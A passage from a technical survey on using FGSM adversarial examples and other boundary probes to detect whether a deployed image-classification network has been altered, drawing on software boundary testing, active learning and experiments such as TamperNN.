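Uncertainty about the alteration has a similar effect. Suppose half of the likely alterations change the label of 90% of the probes and the other half change none. The average is 45%, which the formula converts to a 99.7% chance of detection with ten probes. The true chance is about 50%, and adding more probes from the same pool won't improve it. Using different seed inputs and different pairs of classes would help more.

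Dependence between probes can also be an advantage. Suppose two probes lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary, and the boundary is equally likely to move either way, always far enough to pass one of them. Each probe changes label half the time, so the formula gives a 75% chance that at least one changes, but in this case exactly one changes every time.

### Boundary value analysis in software testing

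Software testers have used such pairs for decades. A program divides its inputs into groups that it handles differently, and a common bug puts the border between two groups in the wrong place. In boundary value analysis, testers look for these bugs by trying inputs close to where each border should be. White and Cohen (1980), in *A Domain Strategy for Computer Program Testing*, showed that, under certain assumptions, test points within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each border reliably detect errors larger than $\varepsilon$. The number of points needed grows only linearly with the number of input variables.

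Hamburg and Roman (2025), in *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus*, explain the version now taught to testers. Their example is a form that accepts login names of 6 to 15 characters. The most useful lengths to test are 5 and 6 at one end and 15 and 16 at the other. They list ten ways to get the lower limit wrong by choosing the wrong comparison operator, and lengths 5 and 6 expose eight of them. Tests at 4 and 7 catch the other two. Code that rejects a name as too short only when its length equals 5 wrongly accepts a name of 4 characters, and code that rejects every length other than 6 wrongly rejects a name of 7.

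Hamburg and Roman recommend testing software at boundary values because developers are more likely to make mistakes there. Neural networks have no mistyped operators, but there is also a geometric reason to test near boundaries, and it holds for networks too. A slight shift in a decision boundary affects the inputs next to it first.

Zhao, Lyu and Min describe testing with one point on the border and another just outside it in *A New Software Testing Approach Based on Domain Analysis*. A misplaced border goes undetected only if the correct border passes between the two points, which is unlikely when they are very close. They also compare the set of inputs a specification covers with the set the program accepts, which is similar to comparing two networks. In one example, one set is a circle and the other is a square inside it, standing on one corner. The two shapes share their leftmost, rightmost,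 top and bottom points, so tests at those four points alone would find no difference. Probes for a network likewise need to cover many parts of its boundary.

A test can also lie on the wrong side of a border and still give the expected output. In *Avoiding Coincidental Correctness in Boundary Value Analysis*, Hierons describes a utility that gives a 20% discount on electricity to customers who buy at least a certain amount of water. A test customer who buys exactly that much water and no electricity pays the same bill with or without the discount, so the test would pass even if the program set the threshold far too high. Comparing classifiers by their labels avoids this problem, because the labels on the two sides of a decision boundary differ by definition.

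The evidence that boundary tests find more bugs is mixed. Reid (1997), in *An Empirical Analysis of Equivalence Partitioning, Boundary Value Analysis and Random Testing*, compared the three techniques on about 20,000 lines of code from a working avionics system. Boundary value analysis was more than twice as effective as either of the others. Random testing needed roughly 50,000 tests per module to match it, but only 8 to match equivalence partitioning, which takes test inputs from each group of inputs without aiming for the borders. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, had reported that dividing the inputs into groups was of little value compared with random sampling. Their result mainly challenges the use of groups and applies less directly to tests placed beside a border. Reid's result comes from only one system, and *Automated Black-Box Boundary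 Value Detection* (2022) describes the empirical studies of boundary value analysis and equivalence partitioning as giving no clear picture.

The method remains in use. *DSpec2Test* (2026), a tool that generates tests from formal specifications, sets one variable at a time to the edge of its permitted range and leaves the others free. This requires a specification that gives the range, but Dobslaw, de Oliveira Neto and Feldt (2020) note in *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* that most specifications are incomplete or vague. They propose searching the program itself for pairs of similar inputs with very different outputs. They tested the date library of the programming language Julia by adding one year to the library's stated latest date, 31 December of a year about 252 trillion years away. The library raised no error and returned a date whose day was the 28th.

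If a seed image and its FGSM image get different labels, a decision boundary lies between them. In a comparison of two networks, the reference network serves as the specification. Its boundary doesn't have to be correct, because the comparison only checks whether the other network has the same boundary.

### Disagreement-based active learning

Active learning is machine learning in which the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled, usually because labels are expensive. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, give the simplest case, finding a boundary point on a line from 0 to 1. Ten queries that each halve the remaining interval locate it to within a thousandth. It would take about 2,000 random queries to do as well on average, because most of them would fall where the label is already known.

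Cohn and colleagues generalised this with a region of uncertainty, the set of all inputs on which some two classifiers disagree even though both fit all the labels so far. A query outside this region gives the learner no new information. As the region shrinks, a random query is less likely to fall inside it, so random sampling becomes less efficient.

Later work starts from any set $H$ of classifiers and defines its region of disagreement as

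$$\mathrm{DIS}(H) = \{x : h_1(x) \neq h_2(x) \text{ for some } h_1, h_2 \text{ in } H\}.$$

*Activized Learning* (2011) explains why the learner queries only in the region of disagreement. If all the remaining candidates agree on an input and one of them is correct, the learner can infer the label without asking. If $H$ contains two networks, this region consists of exactly the inputs that distinguish them. An owner who knows only the reference network cannot compute the region, but the margin inequality implies that it contains only inputs with small margins when the alteration is small.

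The disagreement coefficient helps to show when one set of probes can cover many possible alterations. It is a standard quantity in the theory that Hanneke (2014) surveys in *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning*. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) defines it using a classifier $h$ and every classifier in some family that disagrees with $h$ on at most a share $r$ of the inputs. The definition compares the share of inputs on which at least two of these classifiers disagree with $r$ itself. For a cut point in the middle of a line, the classifiers disagree only on a strip of width $2r$ around the cut, so the ratio of that share to $r$ is 2. At the other extreme, a family can give any label to any of $n$ inputs. Changing one label at a time then gives classifiers that each differ from $h$ on a share $1/n$ of the inputs, but together they cover every input,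 so the ratio is $n$.

*Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) explains that a low coefficient makes active learning easy because the good classifiers disagree on only a small fraction of examples, and the learner can concentrate on those. The same reasoning suggests which alterations to a network the probes can catch. Rounding a network's weights slightly tends to change all its scores slightly, so labels change only near the boundary and one set of probes can cover many such alterations. Someone who retrains the network on chosen images may be able to change labels almost anywhere, which is closer to the second extreme.

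Cohn and colleagues also found a weakness in the shortcut of querying wherever a single trained network is unsure. They counted an output between 0.1 and 0.9 as unsure and trained a network on a pattern made of two separate regions. The first random sample contained no positive examples from the region on the right, so the network became confident about that whole side, and after ten rounds all its queries had gone to the left. The area where one network is unsure is only part of the region where plausible networks disagree. FGSM probes have the same limitation, because they come from the reference network's boundary and may miss a region that only the compared network has.

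### When other inputs are better

Ordinary test images are enough to detect a large difference between two networks. Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that such images are worth using only when an alteration has badly degraded the network, and in that case FGSM saves little. The separately trained ImageNet networks that Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared disagreed on 15.22% of test images. At that rate, 28 randomly chosen test images have a 99% chance of revealing a difference. Someone checking whether a new version of a network differs from the old one can therefore start with the test set. Ordinary images are less suitable for an owner looking for light tampering, because the two networks may disagree on far fewer than 1% of them.

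A more serious problem for that owner is that some changes lie far from the reference network's boundary. The margin inequality allows these changes only if the scores change a lot at the inputs in question. A backdoor can do this for images that carry a secret pattern while barely changing the scores of other images. The login check that accepts 4 characters is a small example of this problem, since tests at 5 and 6 characters both pass.

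Small changes can also go undetected. Le Merrer and Trédan set all weights below 0.004 to zero in one MNIST network, which changed its accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. Their probes were test images picked for their sensitivity to small random changes in the weights. At least one test image must have changed label, but none of the probes did, so the boundary had evidently moved somewhere else. Such misses matter to an owner who wants assurance that nobody has altered a network, but they don't weaken the evidence when a probe does change label.

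A difference on an artificial image may also not matter in practice. Hamburg and Roman advise testers to separate possible inputs from impossible ones, such as text with a negative length, which are usually outside the scope of testing. An FGSM image is a possible input, because the network accepts it, but a camera is unlikely to produce that exact pattern of pixels. The disagreement rate on FGSM images is therefore the wrong measure for a company deciding whether a new version will serve its customers as well as the old one. In the toy example, 30% of the small-margin inputs changed label, but only 2.3% of all inputs did. The company needs correctly labeled images like those its customers send, so it can tell improvements from new mistakes.

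For an owner checking for tampering, it doesn't matter where the image came from, because a changed label proves that the network has changed even if the image is a meaningless pattern. The changed label doesn't show whether the change is harmful, since harmless compression and sabotage can both alter the label of the same image. Attackers can send any image they like, so a company that expects attacks has reason to care how a new version labels artificial images, even if its customers never send one.

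## How near the boundary does one gradient step land?

FGSM moves every pixel by ε however far away the boundary is, so the new image can land short of the boundary, close to it, or well past it. A changed label shows only that a boundary runs somewhere between the seed image and the new one. People often assume that adversarial examples lie on the boundary because such small changes produce them, but they can lie well beyond it.

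In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) measured how far adversarial examples land from the decision boundary. Their default network was a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and their default attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), a repeated form of FGSM, with 20 steps and a limit of 8/255 on the change to any pixel. The adversarial examples were further from the nearest boundary than the natural images were, with average Euclidean distances of 0.37 and 0.27. On the straight line from a natural image to its adversarial version, the network scored the two classes equally 43% of the way along, on average.

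PGD probably overshot for two reasons. Roth and colleagues chose the smallest limit at which it succeeded on almost every image, which is larger than most images need. PGD also keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, until it has taken all its steps. FGSM shares the first problem because it applies one step size to all images, but the 0.37 figure was not measured with FGSM.

One limit for all images can be too large for some and too small for others. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary show both with their network for ships and planes. They minimised the loss for the wrong class within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 from each image. For one image, the result lay 0.494 away, although the nearest boundary point was only 0.178 away. For another, whose nearest boundary point was 2.14 away, the limit ruled out any adversarial example.

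Attacks that stop as soon as the label changes end near the boundary. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, studied such attacks on text classifiers, where the attacks change words or characters. Some detectors of adversarial text worked mainly because the examples these attacks produced had nearly tied probabilities. When Yin and colleagues let the attacks continue until the wrong label reached a set probability, 0.9 for most of their datasets, two detectors scored below random guessing on a standard measure.

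### Crossing distance

The crossing distance is the smallest step along a given direction that changes a network's label. Let $f(x)$ again be class A's score minus class B's in a two-class network. Suppose the network labels $x$ as A, so that $f(x)$ equals the margin $m$, and let $h$ be the gradient of $f$ with respect to the pixels. With two classes the loss for A rises exactly when $f$ falls, so FGSM moves each pixel against the sign of its component of $h$. If $f$ is linear over the length of the step, then

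$$f(x') = m - \varepsilon \sum_i |h_i|,$$

which reaches zero at

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{m}{\sum_i |h_i|}.$$

The crossing distance is therefore the margin divided by the sum of the absolute values of its gradient's components. In the three-pixel toy classifier, this is 0.4 / 5 = 0.08, the step size at which the label changed.

With more than two classes, each other class has its own crossing distance along the FGSM direction, equal to the predicted class's lead over it divided by the rate at which that lead shrinks. The label changes at the smallest of these distances. The new label may not be the class that started in second place, because the lead over a lower-ranked class can shrink fast enough to reach zero first.

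### Two networks with different crossing distances

Take the earlier linear score over 784 pixels, where every weight is +0.1 or −0.1, and let a positive score mean class A. The absolute weights add up to 78.4. An image with a margin of 2 therefore crosses at 2 / 78.4 = 0.0255. Now suppose that a compared network has the same weights but a lower bias, so that its score is always 0.2 lower. It crosses at 1.8 / 78.4 = 0.0230. A network whose score is 0.2 higher crosses at 0.0281. Leaving clipping aside, the scores after an FGSM step are:

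| Step size | Reference network | Score lower by 0.2 | Score higher by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.024 | 0.12 (A) | −0.08 (B) | 0.32 (A) |
| 0.026 | −0.04 (B) | −0.24 (B) | 0.16 (A) |
| 0.25 | −17.6 (B) | −17.8 (B) | −17.4 (B) |

A step of 0.25, the size that Goodfellow and colleagues used on MNIST, changes the labels of all three networks, so it doesn't distinguish between them. A step of 0.024 leaves the reference network and the network with the lower score with different labels. A step of 0.026 leaves those two with the same label but the network with the higher score with a different one. An owner who doesn't know which way the scores moved therefore needs probes on both sides of the reference network's boundary.

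Using the same step size for every seed image changes which images lie near the boundary, but may not bring more of them there. In this example, a step of 0.024 makes the two networks give different labels only to images whose original score was between 1.88 and 2.08. If the seed images had scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, that would be 2% of them. The networks would already disagree on just as many unchanged images, the 2% with scores below 0.2. A fixed step helps if few images start near the boundary and many have a margin close to what the step removes. Choosing a step size separately for each image could expose the difference between the networks with every image.

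An alteration can also change how fast the score falls. Suppose someone sets to zero the negative weights of 40 pixels that are black in the seed image. Black pixels add nothing to the score, so the seed image still scores 2 on both networks. But FGSM brightens those pixels, and the altered network's score now falls by only 74.4 times the step size. Its crossing distance moves to 0.0269, so the two networks give different labels after a step of 0.026.

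### Searching along the FGSM direction

The simplest way to find the crossing point is to scan, trying many step sizes along the same direction. This needs only one gradient, plus one forward pass for each step size. A scan of the linear example from 0.001 to 0.050 in steps of 0.001 takes 50 forward passes. The last image before the crossing, at 0.025, has a score of 0.04. A scan can also show whether the label changes back at larger step sizes.

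Bisection gets closer with fewer passes. It starts with one step size that keeps the label and one that changes it, tests the midpoint, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Starting from 0 and 0.25, ten forward passes narrow the interval to 0.00024, and the scores at its two ends then differ by 0.02. Ten more passes reduce that difference to about 0.00002, but going that far may be unwise because tiny differences in arithmetic between machines could then cause a false alarm. The two ends always lie on opposite sides of the boundary, so they give an owner the pair of probes needed. If the label changes several times along the line, bisection finds one of the crossings, but not necessarily the first.

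The formula for the crossing distance cannot replace this search in a curved network. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compared a similar first-order estimate, for the Euclidean norm, with the nearest boundary points they could find. The estimates were too short by a factor of about 2 for distances below 0.01, and sometimes by a factor of 20 or more for larger distances. Searching along the gradient direction for the actual crossing was far more accurate, giving distances that averaged 1.06 times the distance to the nearest boundary point. For 7% of the images, though, the line left the range of valid images before it reached a boundary. Their network was small and had only two classes, so these figures may not hold for other networks.

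File formats limit the precision too. Pixel values in an 8-bit image can change only in steps of 1/255, or 0.0039, while the first two networks in the table disagree over a range of step sizes 0.0026 wide. A change of six levels (0.0235) happens to fall inside that range. If the score had dropped by 0.1 instead of 0.2, no whole number of levels would have worked, and some pixels would have had to move by six levels and others by seven. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes a similar fix: round the finished image, then adjust one pixel at a time until the attack works again.

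### Iterated and minimum-distance attacks

Sometimes no step along the first gradient changes the label, and then a scan or bisection finds nothing. Iterated FGSM takes small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y))\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon$ keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. PGD does the same but starts from a random point in that range. Twenty steps take roughly 20 times as much computation as FGSM.

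In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) found that both iterated attacks generally succeeded more often than FGSM across about 2,200 configurations of networks that look for malicious internet traffic. Neither iterated attack stops at the boundary by itself, so making a probe requires stopping at the first change of label and then bisecting between the last two images.

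*DeepFool* (2015) aims directly for the boundary. It replaces the network with a linear approximation, moves the image to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats from the new position until the label changes. Wiyatno and colleagues explain that when there are several classes, it approximates the boundary with each rival class and picks the closest. Each round therefore needs gradients for all the classes it considers, which takes a lot of computation when there are many.

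The original attack measures Euclidean distance, but *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that versions exist for other norms, including the max norm. For two classes, one round of the max-norm version is an FGSM step whose size comes from the crossing-distance formula.

DeepFool's last step multiplies the whole change by slightly more than 1, for example 1.02, to make sure that the image crosses the boundary. In the linear example, this turns a score of 2 into −0.04. The label of this probe changes if the score rises by more than 0.04, but not if it falls. Multiplying by 0.98 instead gives a probe on the near side with a score of 0.04, which can detect a fall of more than 0.04. For their distance measurements, Roth and colleagues added a binary search to DeepFool to land precisely on the boundary.

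The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that produces a chosen label $t$. Its Euclidean version minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The expression inside the outer maximum is positive until class $t$ has the highest score. With $\kappa = 0$, the second term stops falling there, and further movement only increases the first term. With a larger $\kappa$, the second term keeps falling until class $t$ leads the next-highest score by $\kappa$, so a user can choose roughly how far past the boundary a probe should go.

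The attack is slow because it also has to find a good value of $c$. The experiments used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps per image, although 1,000 steps per round usually worked nearly as well. The Euclidean and max-norm versions were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks, but took no more than a few minutes per image.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* also compares how large a change each max-norm attack needed. For FGSM and its iterated version, it searched for the smallest ε that worked. The table gives the average largest change to any pixel over the successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets:

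| Attack | MNIST, easiest wrong class | MNIST, random wrong class | CIFAR-10, easiest wrong class | CIFAR-10, random wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.22 (100%) | 0.26 (42%) | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) |
| Iterated FGSM | 0.14 (100%) | 0.19 (100%) | 0.0078 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.13 (100%) | 0.16 (100%) | 0.0092 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) |

FGSM needed changes more than one and a half times as large as the Carlini-Wagner attack did, even for the easiest class. This matters less for comparing networks than for attacking them, because a probe needs a small margin but doesn't have to be close to its seed image. FGSM followed by bisection can land as near the boundary as the Carlini-Wagner attack, with a tiny fraction of the computation. The slower attacks are worth using when FGSM cannot reach the boundary, when the owner wants to test the boundary with a particular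 class, or when the probes have to look like ordinary images.

### When the gradient is a poor guide

All these methods depend on the reference network's gradient. If the gradient is poor, the images may stay on the seed's side, far from the boundary. Both networks then keep the original label and appear to agree, but they haven't been compared near the boundary, where they might differ. The owner can detect this by measuring the reference network's margin before and after the step.

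If a network's loss is strongly curved, the margin may shrink by less than the formula predicts, or even grow. Comparing the predicted change with the actual one reveals the problem, and an iterated attack usually helps.

*DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, includes a finer check. For each image, it compares the slope that the gradient predicts in ten random directions with the slope measured by moving the image slightly forwards and backwards along each direction. The mismatch was typically between 0.001 and 0.01, which suggests that the gradients were accurate where they were computed. But the test moved each image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.01, much less than a typical FGSM step, so it could not show whether the gradients stayed useful for a whole step.

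FGSM can also fail when a network is very confident. The cross-entropy gradient depends on the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. When the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 and the others to 0, the difference and the gradient are both zero, so FGSM returns the seed image unchanged.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in undefended networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. On one ResNet-20, a standard image classifier, all 1,000 ordinary test images had a gradient of exactly zero because of rounding in 32-bit arithmetic. For one image, softmax turned raw scores of 49.2 and −48.6 into probabilities of exactly 1 and 0. FGSM still works when gradients are tiny but not zero, because it uses only their signs.

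If FGSM leaves images unchanged, two networks that agree on them have agreed only on the seeds. Counting the unchanged images shows how often this happens. Another check is to raise the step limit to the full range from black to white. An attacker is then allowed to turn any image into any other, so the attack should always succeed. At that limit, the ResNet-20 still labelled every image correctly under an improved version of PGD that used the cross-entropy loss.

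Using the gradient of the difference between the raw scores fixes this. With that change, the same attack cut the network's accuracy to 50% at a limit of 64/255 and to zero at the full range. With two classes, this gradient has the same signs as the exact loss gradient, so it gives the same FGSM step.

Defensive distillation is a training method that makes a network's raw scores much larger, about 100 times larger in one experiment, which causes the same rounding to zero. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that dividing the scores by a constant before softmax restores the gradients but that FGSM still fails on these networks, and it does not explain why.

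Some networks contain an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding pixels to a few brightness levels. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so backpropagation through it returns a gradient of zero. The gradient step then leaves the images unchanged, which again reveals the problem. The usual remedy is a surrogate gradient. *DRIFT*, for example, treats the operation on the backward pass as if it returned its input unchanged.

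Randomised layers, which add noise or switch off units at random, produce a different gradient on every run. The same network can also give one image different labels on different runs, especially near the boundary, so a changed label no longer proves that anyone altered the network. An owner can detect the randomness by running the reference network several times on the same image. They can then average the gradient over many runs and compare how often each network gives each label.

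Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image works, but it takes a lot of computation. Roth and colleagues proposed a detector of adversarial examples that adds random noise to the input. When they attacked it with gradients averaged over 100 noisy copies of each image, the share of attacks it caught on their default network fell from 95.0% to 75.5%.

Zero and random gradients are both forms of gradient masking, which can also arise when a gradient simply points in an unhelpful direction. Recent papers use several signs to recognise it:

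- More powerful attacks should succeed more often, and attacks with white-box access should beat those with black-box access. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) applies both checks to its own defence.
- Adversarial examples made on another network should not work better than those made on the network itself. *Fluently Lying* (2026) treats this as the main sign of masking.
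- A larger step limit should not make an attack less successful. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, one network's accuracy under attack was zero at a limit of 64/255 and 45.3% at 255/255.
- The gradient should work better than random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) replaced the gradient of one compression-based defence with noise, and the attack did about as well as before, which suggests that the defence had only masked its gradients.

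Someone making probes can adapt the noise test with almost no extra work by moving each pixel up or down by ε at random and counting how many labels change. If FGSM changes no more labels than these random steps do, its images are no better as probes than noisy copies of the seeds.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training with FGSM can produce a network on which FGSM no longer works. In catastrophic overfitting, as *SORA* (2026) describes it, resistance to multi-step attacks such as PGD suddenly drops to zero during training while resistance to FGSM rises rapidly. For example, in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with a random starting point. The final network correctly labelled 80.80% of ordinary images, 76.62% of FGSM images and 0.00%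 of images made with ten-step PGD.

Such a network is a bad reference for FGSM probes. It labels most of its own FGSM images correctly even though a boundary lies close by in another direction, so those images seldom test the boundary. FGSM can also hide a large difference between two networks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved two versions of one network 100 training batches apart. Between the earlier version and the later one, accuracy on ten-step PGD images fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy on FGSM images also rose, so the later version would look more resistant if judged by FGSM alone.

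An owner can detect the collapse by comparing the direction of the FGSM step with the direction that PGD finds. Pan measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine fell from 0.82 to 0.00 between the two saved versions. This check requires a PGD attack with enough steps. Three were too few in Pan's experiment, where the network's accuracy against three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD defeated the network.

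Researchers have not agreed on why the collapse happens. Zhao and colleagues compare it to a backdoor, arguing that the network learns to treat the FGSM pattern as a trigger that reveals the correct class. Pan found that moving in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the resistance to PGD. Minimizing the training loss would therefore do little to reverse the change. Pan's explanation is compatible with the backdoor account, since it addresses why training fails to correct what the network learns.

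The problem persists because single-step training is much faster. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty fast training methods and still call catastrophic overfitting "a central obstacle". On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training took about 2,000 seconds and PGD training about 7,000. One of the best single-step methods took about 2,600 seconds and resisted AutoAttack, a strong standard set of attacks, on 50.0% of images, compared with 50.5% for the best PGD version.

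Proposed fixes for the collapse include random starting points, step sizes that adapt to each image, and penalties that keep the gradient steady between neighbouring inputs. A random starting point is not always enough, since Zhao and colleagues trained a network with one and it still collapsed. Pan's fix monitors accuracy against ten-step PGD and resets the weights to their running average when that accuracy drops sharply. Combined with a modified training loss, it prevented the collapse in every run on three image datasets. It did not work with plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. If a reference network has already collapsed, its owner can still make probes by running PGD for ten or more steps and bisecting between the last image that keeps the label and the first that changes it.

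## How do FGSM inputs show that a network has been altered?

An owner who has made images close to the reference network's decision boundary can use them to check whether a deployed copy has been altered. The check should detect any change, including harmless compression, so good test images are those whose predicted labels change most easily. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* that integrity checks often rely on fragile identifiers, while proof of copyright, which is used to show that a network is a stolen copy, needs identifiers that survive alteration.

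### The procedure

1. Choose seed inputs from all the classes and label them with the reference network's predictions.
2. Take an FGSM step from each seed on the reference network, starting with a small ε, and keep the images whose label changes. Raise ε until there are enough of them.
3. Save these images in the exact format that the compared network will receive. Run the reference network on the saved files and store its labels.
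4. Send the files to the compared network and count the labels that differ from the stored ones.

Le Merrer and Trédan start with a small ε to keep the images close to the boundary, though finding the step size for each image by bisection would place them more precisely. Saving the image files before storing their labels matters because rounding the pixels to 8 bits can move an image back across the boundary.

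Keeping only the FGSM images whose label changed leaves every probe on the opposite side of the decision boundary from its seed image. *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* (2024) recommends using probes on both sides, and bisecting between each seed and its FGSM image produces them.

The count is easier to interpret if the unchanged seeds are also sent, along with copies of the seeds in which every pixel moves up or down by ε at random. If 40 of 100 probes change label, but only 3 of the noisy copies and 2 of the seeds do, the alteration is small and the direction of the FGSM step exposed it. If 40 probes, 38 noisy copies and 37 seeds change label, the networks differ so much that ordinary images would have been enough to show it.

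This control has to use the seeds that produced the probes, because a small ε selects images that were already near the boundary. These images change label more readily than typical test images, even without an FGSM step.

### TamperNN's four kinds of probe

Le Merrer and Trédan compared four ways of choosing probes:

- **SM** (for "strawman") takes test images at random.
- **GRID** makes each pixel black or white at random. People who alter a network usually try to preserve its accuracy on real images, which leaves the boundary free to move elsewhere, so these meaningless patterns may be sensitive to the change.
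- **WGHT** adds random noise to every weight of the reference network and keeps the test images whose label changes.
- **BADV** (for "boundary adversarial examples") uses FGSM with a small ε, as in the procedure above.

They trained three MNIST networks: a fully connected one with about 670,000 parameters, a convolutional one with 710,000 and a recurrent one with 199,000. For BADV, they set ε so that at least 200 of the 10,000 test images would change label. This took an ε of 0.04 for the fully connected network, 0.08 for the convolutional one and 0.14 for the recurrent one.

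They then altered each network in four ways. Quantisation stores the weights with 8 bits of precision instead of 32. Flooring sets all weights below a threshold to zero. Fine-tuning continued the training on 300 images from the test set. Watermarking embeds a mark of ownership by training the network further on adversarial examples, so that it gives them their original class again. None of this changed the accuracy much:

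| | Fully connected | Convolutional | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.49% | 99.32% | 99.19% |
| Quantised | 98.51% | 99.28% | 99.16% |
| Floored | 97.49% | 98.29% | 98.21% |
| Fine-tuned | 97.54% | 97.99% | 99.17% |
| Watermarked | 97.48% | 98.86% | 99.15% |

### Results on MNIST

Le Merrer and Trédan sent 100 probes of each kind to every altered network and repeated each experiment ten times. In every case, fewer than 2% of the SM images changed label. A set of 100 SM images failed to detect quantisation of the fully connected and recurrent networks.

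Test images can also reveal the change. Fine-tuning lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 1.33 percentage points, so its predicted label must have changed on at least 1.33% of the test images. At that rate, by the probe-count formula, 100 random test images have a 74% chance of including at least one whose predicted label changed.

BADV did best on average. On the recurrent network, flooring changed the labels of 79.1% of the BADV probes. Watermarking changed 86%, even though it lowered the network's accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points, a net loss of four test images in 10,000, and changed none of the SM images' labels.

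Watermarking is also unusually easy for FGSM inputs to detect. It trains the network to give adversarial examples their original labels, while BADV probes are adversarial examples that the owner has stored with their changed labels, so the training pushes the network directly away from the stored labels. Flooring has no such connection to FGSM, so the 79.1% is better evidence.

A second reservation is that Le Merrer and Trédan compared BADV with random test images, not with the seeds of the BADV probes. They chose ε to change the labels of a few hundred of the 10,000 test images, so the seeds were probably much closer to the boundary than most test images. Some of BADV's advantage over SM may come from this selection rather than from the FGSM step.

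WGHT did best on the fully connected network, where about half of its probes changed label after fine-tuning and 38.5% did after flooring. The noise used to select these probes changed each weight by up to 0.07, close to the flooring threshold of 0.0727, so the probes had already been tested with changes of about the right size. WGHT did worse than both GRID and BADV on the recurrent network. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that the recurrent architecture may be less sensitive to small weight changes.

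GRID came second on average, although making its probes requires only the image size. GRID, WGHT and BADV probes cover different parts of the boundary, so an owner with white-box access to the reference network could combine them in one set.

### Trojans and larger networks

Le Merrer and Trédan also tested a trojan (a backdoor) on a different convolutional network, which had an accuracy of 93.97%. Two versions of the trojan lowered this to 93.40% and 93.69%, and each changed the labels of about 5% of the SM images. This is far more than the drop in accuracy, so most of the changes either cancelled out or replaced one wrong label with another.

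About 45% of the GRID probes changed label. If the probes are independent, ten of them detect the trojan 99.8% of the time, compared with 42% for ten test images. Le Merrer and Trédan did not try BADV on the trojans, so this result supports using probes far from real images but is not evidence about FGSM.

The experiments on larger networks leave out BADV too. Le Merrer and Trédan floored the weights of five pre-trained image classifiers, VGG16, VGG19, ResNet50, MobileNet and DenseNet121, which have between 4 million and 144 million parameters. They then compared SM with WGHT on each, using 10,000 photographs of faces as the pool of images. The networks had not learned to classify the people in the photographs, but this doesn't matter because only a change of label counts. WGHT consistently did better than SM, in one case by a factor of 15. At the lowest threshold, 0.00001, neither kind of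 probe detected anything.

*TamperNN*'s evidence for FGSM probes therefore comes from three small digit classifiers and four alterations.

### Alterations that the probes missed

To find the limits of detection, Le Merrer and Trédan floored the fully connected network at thresholds from 0 to 0.1 in steps of 0.001 and tested it with SM and WGHT probes. They describe two kinds of failure.

The alteration at a threshold of 0.004, described earlier, went undetected. It must have changed the label the network gave to some test images, so a larger or better-chosen set of probes could have detected it.

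At a threshold of 0.003, the accuracy stayed the same and Le Merrer and Trédan found no input that revealed the alteration. If no test image changed label, no selection from the test set can reveal it. An FGSM image might, because it doesn't have to be in the test set, but they did not run BADV at this threshold.

In the cases of light flooring that the probes detected, 1% to 10% of the WGHT images changed label, compared with 0.01% to 0.5% of the SM images. At the low end of each range, a 99% chance of detecting the change requires 459 WGHT probes or about 46,000 random test images. The MNIST test set contains only 10,000 images.

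### Scoring when labels are unstable

A single changed label proves that a network has been altered only if labels don't change for other reasons. Running the reference network repeatedly on one computer is not enough to establish this.

In *iNNformant*, Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021) made images that one unaltered network labels differently on different processors. They used a version of iterated FGSM that reverses direction whenever it crosses the boundary and takes smaller steps as the two leading classes approach a tie. They aimed to bring the two classes' probabilities within 0.000001 of each other, then refined the image using four types of cloud processor until the label on one type differed from the label on the rest. This worked for 70.5% of 400 pictures of clothing and 28.25% of 400 CIFAR-10 images. In one example, the network labeled a picture a shirt with a probability of 50.00011%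 on an AMD processor, but a coat on two older Intel processors.

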